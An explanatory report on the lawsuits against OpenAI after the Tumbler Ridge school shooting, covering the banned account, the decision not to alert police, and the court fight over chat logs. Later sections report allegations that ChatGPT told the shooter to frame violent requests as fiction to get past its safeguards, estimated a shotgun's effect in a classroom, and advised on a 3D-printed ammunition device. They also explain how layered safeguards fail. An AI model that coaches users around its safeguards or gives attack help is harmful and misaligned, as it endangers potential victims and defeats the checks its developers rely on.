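# The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI

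## What happened in Tumbler Ridge, and how is ChatGPT involved?

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had closed her account because of messages about violence, but it had not told the police. Relatives of the dead, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 lawsuits in November. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI should have warned the police, and OpenAI says it had no legal duty to do so. As of 5 December 2026, no court has ruled on who is to blame.

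### The attack

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town that had 2,399 residents at the 2021 census. Its secondary school takes grades 7 to 12 and had 191 students in the 2025–26 school year. Van Rootselaar had dropped out of the school at 14.

On the afternoon of 10 February she shot dead her mother, Jennifer Jacobs, aged 39, and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then drove to the school, about 1.5 kilometres away. At about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also serves as Tumbler Ridge's local police, received a report of an active shooter. According to the B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a news release issued the next day, the first officers arrived within two minutes. They came under fire as they approached the building. Within minutes of going in they found the shooter dead, apparently by suicide. Officers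 then took more than 100 students and staff to a community centre.

Six people died at the school: Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old educational assistant, three girls aged 12, and two boys aged 12 and 13. The B.C. RCMP consulted the families before naming all eight victims, two days after the attack, in *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Early reports gave higher casualty numbers, and some of them still circulate. The B.C. RCMP's first-evening release, *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026), listed nine victims dead because police wrongly believed that a wounded girl or woman had died on the way to hospital. They corrected the toll the next day. Some outlets put the number of wounded at 25 and others at 27. The release listed two people flown to hospital and about 25 others whom medical staff were assessing at the local clinic,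 which adds up to the 27 injured given in a correction to the Canadian Press story by Joannou, Shen and Depner (2026). By the next day, the RCMP reported that staff had found no discernible physical injuries in the people taken to the clinic. The police figure for people who survived with serious wounds is therefore two, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman. The woman left hospital within a week. The girl, who was shot in the head, has a permanent brain injury and stayed in hospital until October.

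Police already knew the household from earlier mental-health calls, according to several reports, including Michigan Public's *Suspect in Canada school shooting was an 18-year-old* (2026). At some point in the two years before the shooting, officers had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. On 13 February, the B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) stated that the force had never seized the main gun used at the school and did not know where it came from. A court filing that came to light in November alleges that the RCMP had returned a gun the shooter later used. This history matters to the lawsuits because their central claim depends on what the police would have done with a tip from OpenAI.

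### ChatGPT and the banned account

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of what the user has written. People use it to draft letters, write code, look things up and talk about their troubles, sometimes for hours at a time. The messages pass through OpenAI's systems and the company can read them, though a long exchange can feel like a private conversation.

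In a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company reviews accounts (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system called a classifier first scores messages for signs of a given kind of content, such as violence, and flags accounts that may have broken the rules. Employees then decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and, separately, whether the case warrants a referral, meaning a report to the police on the company's own initiative. OpenAI can therefore close an account without reporting the user to the police.

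O'Leary confirmed that the automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, that people reviewed it, and that OpenAI shut it down. The company did not report the user because, in her words, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for reporting a user at the time. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had argued over the decision.

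After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system meant to recognise banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the shooter's name had become public. It then passed the account to the police.

A second issue, besides the warning that went no further than OpenAI, is what ChatGPT said in its replies. In two articles this autumn, the American magazine Mother Jones published conversations in which ChatGPT reportedly gave Van Rootselaar advice about weapons and about getting around its own safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises both articles and notes that the later one relies on several unnamed sources. A court could decide the two issues differently. It could find that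 OpenAI had no duty to call the police but sold a dangerous product, or that it had a duty to call but its product was not dangerous.

### How the police and the public found out

By coincidence, OpenAI met with the British Columbia government on the day of the shooting and the day after to discuss possibly opening an office in the province. iNFOnews' *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* reports the timeline that Premier David Eby gave reporters. The first meeting, with the province's minister of state for artificial intelligence, took place at around 1:30 p.m., ten minutes after the emergency call. The second, with Eby's principal secretary, came a couple of hours after the police had named Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's representatives raised no concerns at either meeting. On 12 February the company asked the principal secretary how to contact the RCMP.

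We can conclude little from OpenAI's silence at the first meeting, because the police had not yet named anyone. The second meeting is more awkward for the company, though Eby's timeline does not establish whether the people in the room knew about the banned account. Eby told reporters that the time frame angered him.

The Wall Street Journal made the account public on 20 February. That day an RCMP spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shootings. According to iNFOnews' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack*, Clark called the newspaper's headline about OpenAI staff raising "alarms" months earlier "somewhat misleading", because the company had flagged the account internally but told no authority until after the attack. Nobody has shown that the RCMP received a warning from OpenAI and ignored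 it.

### The parties

Families of victims brought the earlier suits, seven of which were in the federal court for the Northern District of California by the start of September, when 30 more plaintiffs joined (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The new plaintiffs were teachers at the school and people who had been students there on the day of the shooting. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, calling it "inexcusable" that the company had walked away from mediation, a negotiation with a neutral go-between (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

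The province hosted OpenAI in February, later criticized the company publicly, and has been a plaintiff since September. Its complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Altman is a defendant alongside OpenAI. In the spring he wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. His apology does not settle whether the law required OpenAI to alert them, and the company's lawyers argue that the law did not.

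The RCMP is still investigating the shooting. Soon after the first press reports, the B.C. government (2026) announced that police were seeking orders requiring technology companies, including AI firms, to preserve possible evidence.

### Timeline

- June 2025: OpenAI's automated system flags Van Rootselaar's account. The company bans it and does not tell the police.
- 10 February 2026: Van Rootselaar kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge, then herself.
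- 12 February 2026: OpenAI asks the province how to reach the RCMP.
- 20 February 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports on the banned account, and the RCMP confirms that OpenAI made contact after the attack.
- 26 February 2026: OpenAI sets out its account of the ban in a letter to Solomon.
- 29 April 2026: Families of victims sue OpenAI.
- 2 September 2026: Lawyers announce 30 more suits, from school staff and students.
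- 18 September 2026: News breaks that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss, as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported.
- 21 September 2026: British Columbia files its own suit.
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI and Altman file a further motion, against all 41 suits.
- 3 December 2026: A judge orders the release of most of the shooter's chat logs.

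### Allegations and findings

All 41 cases are civil. In a civil suit, one party accuses another of wronging it and asks a court for a remedy, usually money. The plaintiff normally has to show that its version is more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses is liable rather than guilty of a crime. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt, and the penalty can be prison.

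The shooting has also led to a criminal case against someone with no known tie to OpenAI. In October, American authorities arrested James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, who uses female pronouns. Prosecutors allege that she conspired with Van Rootselaar online and helped to set up an attempted livestream of the killings. A grand jury found probable cause to pursue the case and indicted her, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). She pleaded not guilty on 22 October, and her trial was set for December, according to Owen's *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court* (2026). The Bryant case may still matter to the civil suits. The day after the attack, the RCMP believed that Van Rootselaar had acted alone. If a jury finds that another person knew of the plan and helped,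 OpenAI's lawyers will be able to argue that this person shares the blame.

Claims in a civil complaint should be read with the same caution as criminal charges. OpenAI has confirmed that the account was flagged, reviewed by employees and banned, that it did not refer the case to the authorities, and that Van Rootselaar had a second account, so those facts are not in serious dispute. The plaintiffs also claim, McIntyre reported, that two of the employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has tested that claim.

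The next big ruling, on a motion to dismiss, would not settle the matter either. In such a motion, a defendant asks the court to end a case before it hears evidence. The judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff any remedy. If the families win at this stage, they will have shown that their claims are legally possible but will still have to prove them. If OpenAI wins, the court may never decide what its employees knew.

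In the one notable recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not given compelling reasons to keep the chat logs sealed. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had presented herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases", but wrote only that ChatGPT had "allegedly" answered certain requests. Her order makes most of the logs public on 8 December. Conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now while the two sides work out a narrower sealing proposal.

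## What did OpenAI know in June 2025, and why did it not tell the police?

By the end of June 2025, OpenAI knew that a ChatGPT user in Canada had spent several days describing gun violence, and that some of its own employees feared she might act on it. Its leaders decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold for referral to the police. OpenAI has confirmed much of this, but it disputes what the plaintiffs say about who made the decision and why.

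Most of the detail about the messages comes from people who described them to reporters or lawyers. Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that none of the June 2025 chat logs were public yet, so anyone judging OpenAI's decision not to tell the police before then had to rely on other people's summaries.

### The flag

OpenAI confirmed the automated flag as soon as the story broke. It said the systems that raised the flag scan for misuse of ChatGPT, including use that may further violence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

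Accounts of what the classifier found differ. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the first report on the case, cited people familiar with the matter who described scenarios involving gun violence. The complaint filed in April by the family of the girl with the head wound uses stronger words, alleging that the systems flagged "gun violence activity and planning" (quoted in Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR, 2026).

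A scenario can be a story, a fantasy or a rehearsal, whereas planning implies that the writer intends to act. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, ruled out only planning that was "credible and imminent", which leaves open whether the reviewers saw plans that looked vague or far off.

### The people who read the messages

OpenAI has confirmed that employees then reviewed the account. The plaintiffs say they were the Intelligence and Investigations team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this team and the legal department report to him. He said they work out the standards for reporting users to the police and apply them to hard cases.

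OpenAI had few reviewers. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it published a summary of its safety policy, quoted by Mother Jones, that described "a small team trained on our usage policies" with the authority to ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. In the article, a woman called Sarah, who used to read such messages, felt that she "read people's diaries for a living". By the spring of 2026, ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, who sent it more than 2.5 billion queries a day. If a classifier flagged only one query in a million, reviewers would still have more than 2,500 to read each day.

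The investigators had also been looking mainly for problems other than violence. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while conversations with the chatbot were feeding some users' delusions or thoughts of suicide, the investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law requires it, material showing the sexual exploitation of children. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its automated systems were scanning for violence by June 2025, since they caught Van Rootselaar, but judging whether a teenager means what she writes takes quite different skills from tracing a propaganda network.

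The plaintiffs describe the reviewers as trained threat-assessment professionals. O'Leary's letter gives some reason to doubt this. She wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, which suggests that they were less involved in June 2025. If so, the staff who wanted to call the police may have had less expertise than the complaints claim, and the leaders who said no may have had no better advice.

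OpenAI reportedly made only 15 to 30 referrals to the police a year. Under the August policy, it "may" refer a case when reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, which left reviewers free not to report even those cases.

People who know the company disagree about how seriously it took this work. One person with direct knowledge of its safety operations told Mother Jones that the leaders responsible for safety care a great deal about preventing harm, and that the triggers for a referral can vary with each country's rules. A senior source elsewhere in the industry thought that safety tends to lose out as companies compete for users and investment. Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, the year before the review, and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He blamed the lack of regulation, telling Bond that the only people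 examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product.

### The debate

About a dozen employees discussed what to do about the account, according to The Wall Street Journal. Some of them saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had considered contacting the police. Mother Jones wrote that the company later confirmed the Journal's sequence of events. But O'Leary's letter covers only the flag, the human review, the ban and the decision not to refer the case to the police. She did not mention a disagreement or say what the reviewers had recommended.

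It is unclear how many employees wanted to tell the police. The Journal reported that "some" did. According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs say two of the reviewers recommended it. In the September complaints, as Bond reported them, the whole investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. These versions could all be true, for instance if two people wrote a recommendation on behalf of their team. The number matters because OpenAI's refusal would be much harder to defend if the whole team disagreed with it. If only two people in a group of twelve were worried, that would be an ordinary disagreement over a hard case. The employees' messages to each other from that month would probably show how many wanted to tell the police.

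Press accounts also differ on who made the final decision. The Next Web (2026), like the Journal, reported that leaders overruled the staff, and added that the leaders had applied a "higher threshold". Fortune (2026), also summarising the Journal's report, wrote that the dozen employees themselves decided not to alert the authorities. The Journal's text does not support Fortune's version, which was probably an error made in shortening the story.

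### The threshold

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that, at that time, a user's activity had to show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" to justify a referral. A reviewer therefore had to believe both that the threat was real and that the user might carry it out soon.

O'Leary's letter gives the best clue to how this worked in practice. She wrote that OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" with ChatGPT. The older criteria presumably worked best when a user did discuss them. Someone who wrote about shootings for days without naming a place or a date could alarm everyone who read the messages and still not meet the criteria.

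Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so on a literal reading of "imminent", the leaders may have been right that no attack was about to happen in June 2025. But the police, a doctor or a relative might have stepped in during those eight months, and a rule that requires imminent danger will tend to miss people who wait months before attacking. OpenAI's defence that it applied its threshold correctly is therefore compatible with the critics' complaint that the threshold was a bad one. OpenAI chose that threshold itself, and whether the law required more of it is a separate question.

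OpenAI has since largely stopped defending the old rule. O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria the company would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine those criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so the revision would have begun before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. If the looser criteria were in use by the winter, reviewing the June case again might have led to a referral before the attack.

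### The arguments for and against a referral

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement may cause individuals and families. Users tell ChatGPT things they might tell nobody else. If OpenAI reported someone by mistake, police could go to the home of a novelist or an angry teenager who never meant any harm and ask them to explain their private writing.

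Michael German, a civil liberties advocate who investigated violent extremism as an FBI agent, has no stake in the company but shares these worries. He told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have often responded badly to the reports they did get. He still thinks a company whose product can encourage people to do harm should be liable for that harm.

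Some OpenAI employees reportedly argued for telling the police because they saw the messages as a sign of real violence to come. Another reason comes from threat assessment, the field in which psychologists and police officers try to judge who is likely to attack. Before many mass shootings, several people each saw a warning sign, but nobody put the signs together. OpenAI had the messages but probably knew nothing about the user beyond what she did on ChatGPT. The local police knew about the mental-health calls and the seized guns and, according to Mother Jones, had also gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. A referral would have let officers read the messages alongside that history. Mother Jones concluded that it is difficult to know whether this would have prevented the attack.

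The Journal found that Van Rootselaar had also used Roblox, a platform where users make and share games, to build a game simulating a mass shooting, and had posted online pictures of herself at a gun range. It did not say when she made the game or posted the pictures, so it is unclear whether a reviewer who searched for her in June 2025 would have found anything.

OpenAI's policy on self-harm may have made the risk harder to see. The company said in its August summary that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. There are good reasons for that, since a police visit can make things worse for someone in despair. But Mother Jones described suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings, and Van Rootselaar had a history of it. A reviewer who treats suicidal messages as private and only violent ones as a possible police matter may miss that the two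 together can indicate a higher risk of violence.

Critics suspect that the company also had self-interested reasons. A threat-assessment specialist in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often "talk themselves out of" reporting because they dwell on the consequences of a wrongful report. They then have a written record of their concern, which looks terrible if the person goes on to kill. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the ban was an attempt to limit corporate risk by getting rid of a troublesome customer. Both spoke anonymously, and neither claimed to have taken part in the June discussion, so their accounts are informed suspicion rather than evidence.

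The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept quiet because reporting such users would expose it to liability and could slow its progress towards an IPO, the first sale of its shares to the public, according to Dupré in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*. Dupré cited no document or witness for that motive. Liability and a delayed IPO are plausible worries for a company in OpenAI's position, but so are privacy and false positives, and the public record does not show how much each one influenced OpenAI's decision.

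### The ban and the second account

OpenAI told the police nothing until after the attack, and in the meantime Van Rootselaar went on talking to ChatGPT through her second account.

OpenAI treats opening a new account after a ban as evasion. O'Leary promised to improve the system for recognising banned users, to prevent "attempts to evade our safeguards". On a page about child sexual exploitation, OpenAI also says that its investigations team watches for banned users who do this.

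The plaintiffs reply that "there were no safeguards to evade". They point to a customer service message, quoted by Dupré, in which OpenAI tells people that they can open a new account with the same email address after 30 days, or immediately with a different one. The plaintiffs allege that the shooter followed this advice. They also object to the word "ban", which OpenAI and Altman have both used, arguing that a company has not banned people if it explains to them how to return.

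Both versions could be true, since OpenAI could have had a system for catching returning users while its customer service was helping them return. The significance of the message depends on who received it. The passage counts the 30 days from the "deletion" of an account, which could also describe people closing their own accounts and later changing their minds. If OpenAI sent the advice to users it had removed for violence, it will struggle to call the second account an evasion. If the message was general help text, the plaintiffs will need to show that Van Rootselaar saw it, or at least that it reflected how the company treated people in her position.

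The detection system failed whether or not the second account was in the user's real name. Dupré took O'Leary's letter to mean that it was, which would make the failure more embarrassing, but the letter does not quite establish that. Once OpenAI had a name, it could have identified the first account and then traced the second through some other detail the two had in common.

### Who made the decision?

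The Journal did not name the leaders who decided against a referral, but the plaintiffs who sued in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the investigators. That team, led by the veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations, public policy and the company's political relationships. The plaintiffs also allege that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about whether to take safety concerns to the police.

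One of these complaints, from Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, alleges that Lehane or "someone in his chain of command" made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The complaint alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something is true but has no direct knowledge of it. Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the victims and their families, told Bond that Lehane, who is not a defendant, had been thinking about the political and public-relations fallout rather than the safety of the community.

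Kwon rejected this in a statement to NPR. He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane in any way. He also called it "completely untrue" that political or public-relations factors played a part. He said the people on these teams come to work knowing they may have to make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives, and that he thinks about Tumbler Ridge and its victims every day.

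His denial deserves some weight because it is specific and company records could quickly expose it if it were false. The plaintiffs have so far countered it only with a belief about how the company works. But Kwon is hardly a neutral witness, since the investigators report to him. In the remarks that Bond quoted, he did not say who had made the final decision or deny that the investigators had recommended a report. He objected to false claims about "individuals who were not involved" but named only Lehane, so his position on Altman's role is unclear. Even if the plaintiffs are wrong about Lehane, they could still be right that someone senior turned the investigators down.

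### Altman's apology

Altman had apologised several months before the September complaints. In March, he promised an apology to Premier Eby and to Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge. *Incident 1375*, the AI Incident Database's collection of press reports on the case, records that the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, remarked on the month-long wait when his letter of apology became public on 24 April. OpenAI confirmed to Fortune that the letter was genuine and declined to comment further.

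Altman said in the letter that he was sorry, that words could never be enough, and that an apology was needed to recognise the harm and loss the town had suffered. This goes further than O'Leary's letter, in which she had called the events an unspeakable tragedy and explained why the company made no referral. But it does not contradict her explanation, because Altman could regret the outcome and still believe that his staff had followed the rules in place at the time.

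Fortune reported that Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" for the devastation the families had suffered. Seven of the families sued five days after the letter appeared.

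## What did ChatGPT tell the shooter, and why did its safeguards not stop it?

According to two Mother Jones articles from this autumn, ChatGPT discussed weapons and shooting tactics with Van Rootselaar, praised a gun accessory she had made, and suggested how to get around its own safeguards. The magazine has not named its sources and the chat logs are still sealed, so outsiders cannot yet check the quotations in context. The judge who ruled on the logs has given the articles some indirect support. It is still uncertain why the safeguards failed in these conversations, but OpenAI has acknowledged several general weaknesses. A reporter who tested ChatGPT two months after the attack also got help planning a shooting.

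### What the first lawsuits alleged

In March, well before any of the chat logs were public, the family of a critically wounded child sued OpenAI. ASIS, an association for security professionals, reported that the family alleged ChatGPT had helped the shooter, Van Rootselaar.

The families who sued on 29 April alleged that ChatGPT, specifically the GPT-4o model, played a crucial role in the attack, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Mother Jones quoted their claim that the shooter used ChatGPT "to plan their attack".

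These are conclusions about the chats, not excerpts from them. Someone can plan an attack while using a chatbot and get little help from it, for example by typing out fantasies that it declines to continue. In the spring, the public still did not know how ChatGPT had replied to the shooter.

### The September article

On 24 September, Mother Jones published what it presented as quotations from the chats. The reporter, Mark Follman, has investigated mass shootings for 14 years.

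According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), Follman reported that OpenAI had closed one of Van Rootselaar's accounts because she sought advice about mass killings in scenarios targeting a famous real shopping mall. If so, the employees who reviewed the account in June 2025 saw a specific target, a detail that O'Leary later said a user planning violence might not mention. But a famous mall could also be the setting for a fantasy, and Van Rootselaar attacked a different place.

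Follman reported that ChatGPT, on the shooter's second account, advised her to present violent situations as fictional or hypothetical so that its safeguards would not interfere. It reportedly told her, "You can still be twisted," and, after she presented one question as hypothetical, described how effective a type of shotgun would be in confined spaces, including a classroom, and estimated how many people an attacker might hit.

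If the quotations are accurate, the advice on evasion may be harder for OpenAI to explain than the answer about the shotgun. Hunters and shooting magazines discuss how shotguns perform, although they do not usually estimate casualties in a classroom. But ChatGPT would have told the user how to deceive it, which would weaken the explanation companies often give, that people who get past their safeguards are skilled at deceiving the system.

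It is unclear whether Van Rootselaar used any of this advice. Authorities said she entered the school with a long gun and a modified handgun, OPB reported. That description is too vague to show whether the chats influenced her choice of weapons.

The article's main weakness as evidence is that Follman did not disclose where he got the conversations, as The Canadian Press noted both in that story and in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Readers cannot tell whether he saw the complete logs or a selection made by someone with an interest in the lawsuits. Even an accurately quoted selection could mislead, for example by leaving out refusals or offers of help. Follman does have some experience with this kind of material, because he had already obtained chat logs in the case of the 2025 Florida State University shooting.

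OpenAI did not respond to multiple requests for comment from The Canadian Press. Follman was also still trying to get answers from the company after his article came out, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). A company may stay silent because a story is true, or because it faces dozens of lawsuits and its lawyers have advised it not to comment.

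The story then spread widely. Harrison Dupré (2026) retold it in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* for the technology site Futurism and wrote that ChatGPT appeared to have been the teenager's close confidant. In November, the Canadian news site The Tyee published Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026), which repeats a quotation from the September article. These publications depend on Follman's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

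### The November article

Follman also wrote the November report about 3D printing, which first appeared in Mother Jones and this time quoted several unnamed sources. He reported that Van Rootselaar had used a 3D printer to make an ammunition device with the name "Jess" on it. According to The Canadian Press, ChatGPT called the device "super cute" and later advised her on how to make it work better.

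Some of the headlines about this article went further than the details. Armed with Reason (2026) wrote in the gun violence newsletter *GVPanorama* that ChatGPT had helped her "build the guns". *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described the advice as covering how to assemble and use weapons accessories. An accessory can make a gun more dangerous, but advice on accessories is a narrower allegation than help with building a gun.

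Follman also reported that during the same period Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to discuss homemade explosives and methods of suicide, and to write graphic stories about mass shootings.

### The fight over the chat logs

The police have probably had the conversations for months. In March the RCMP sought an order for OpenAI to hand over data about the shooter's ChatGPT accounts, and told the court that the company was not under investigation, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). When The Canadian Press asked in September whether the RCMP had seen the chats, Staff Sergeant Clark did not answer directly, but said that every company that received a request from investigators had complied.

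OpenAI has been less cooperative with the province's privacy regulator. British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, whose office is independent of the government, asked the company for information as part of an investigation, then ordered it to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported at the end of October. The company may have legitimate objections to how much the regulator can demand, but the challenge delays an inquiry that does not depend on the plaintiffs or on OpenAI's own account.

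In California, OpenAI and Altman also tried to keep the logs sealed under the Stored Communications Act, an American law that prohibits certain disclosures of users' electronic communications. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She called its argument about provincial privacy law a "vague reference" and noted that the requests had been pending for at least a month without anyone from British Columbia claiming a privacy interest, The Canadian Press reported.

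Corley also considered a blanket request for secrecy especially inappropriate because media coverage had already made many of the conversations public. This is the best evidence so far that Mother Jones' quotations are broadly genuine, since a judge deciding whether to unseal the logs would be unlikely to give that reason if the published chats were invented. But Corley did not vouch for any particular quotation.

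Her order supports the November article in a similar way. The conversations that remain sealed for now include some with "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked to redact. They also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused, noting that ChatGPT had allegedly answered requests for violent sexual fantasies.

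Once the logs are released, readers will be able to check how often ChatGPT refused requests and whether it ever encouraged Van Rootselaar to get help. They will still not see the most sensitive exchanges about weapons, so the November article will be harder to check than the September one.

### Which model did she use?

ChatGPT has run on a series of models, each of which OpenAI trains separately. The plaintiffs who sued in April named GPT-4o. That fits the shooter's first account, since OpenAI did not make GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, the default until August 2025, two months after OpenAI banned the account.

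The second account was in use around the time of that change, so some of the replies that Mother Jones quoted may have come from GPT-4o and others from GPT-5. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as safer. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company's August summary of its safety policy, reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If most of the harmful replies came from GPT-4o, OpenAI could argue that it had already replaced the model at fault, but it could not make that argument about replies from GPT-5.

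A 25 percent reduction would still leave about three quarters of the undesirable responses in place, and the figure covers mental health emergencies, not requests for help hurting other people.

### How the safeguards work

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

The innermost layer is the model's training. A language model first learns from text that includes crime fiction and news reports about massacres. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and score the answers it produces. If refusing dangerous requests consistently scores higher than helping with them, the model becomes more likely to refuse. It has no list of forbidden topics, and whether it refuses depends partly on how closely a new request resembles the dangerous ones in its training.

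With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from a simple choice between answering and refusing to a method called safe completions. This method trains the model to help as far as it safely can, for example with a partial or very general answer. It is useful for questions that could be innocent or dangerous, but the model has to judge how much detail is too much.

OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model. Some of them check ChatGPT's replies and block those that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. The company decides how high a classifier's score must be before the system acts. A lower cut-off stops more dangerous replies but also interrupts more novelists and history students. OpenAI admitted in the August summary that its systems had failed to block some content they should have, usually because a classifier had scored it as less serious than it was.

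Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she was a minor, so the stricter settings for minors might have applied to her. But OpenAI wrote that it adds protections when it knows that a user is under 18, and it may not have considered a remark in a chat enough to know her age.

The outermost layer, employees' review of whole accounts, works too slowly to stop a harmful reply. It also failed on the second account, and it is unclear why. The classifiers may have missed her conversations because she was now presenting them as fiction. They may also have flagged some conversations without anyone acting in time. The chat logs will not show whether the classifiers flagged anything, because they contain her messages and ChatGPT's replies but not the scores OpenAI's systems gave them.

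### Why the safeguards fail

A crime novelist and a future attacker can send ChatGPT the same request, and the model has only the text to judge by. Refusing to write about violence at all would make it useless for much of literature, but if it accepted every claim that a request is for a story, the safeguards would stop only people who did not think to make that claim.

A better test is whether the answer would be just as useful outside the story. A writer can make a school scene frightening without an accurate assessment of which gun works best in a small room. By that test, ChatGPT should not have given the reported answer about the shotgun, whatever reason the user gave for asking.

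It is stranger that ChatGPT would explain how to disguise a request. A plausible explanation is that chatbots learn to offer an acceptable alternative when they refuse something, such as a less graphic version of a scene. This is usually helpful, but when someone wants forbidden information, the chatbot can end up teaching them how to ask for it.

Violent scenarios are also poor evidence of what someone will do. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported on a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he attacked his school. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and that the company is not aware of any violence by him since. ChatGPT could have declined to write those scenarios without anyone deciding whether he was dangerous. Refusing a request is much less serious than sending the police to someone's home, so a company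 can reasonably do it on weaker evidence.

OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

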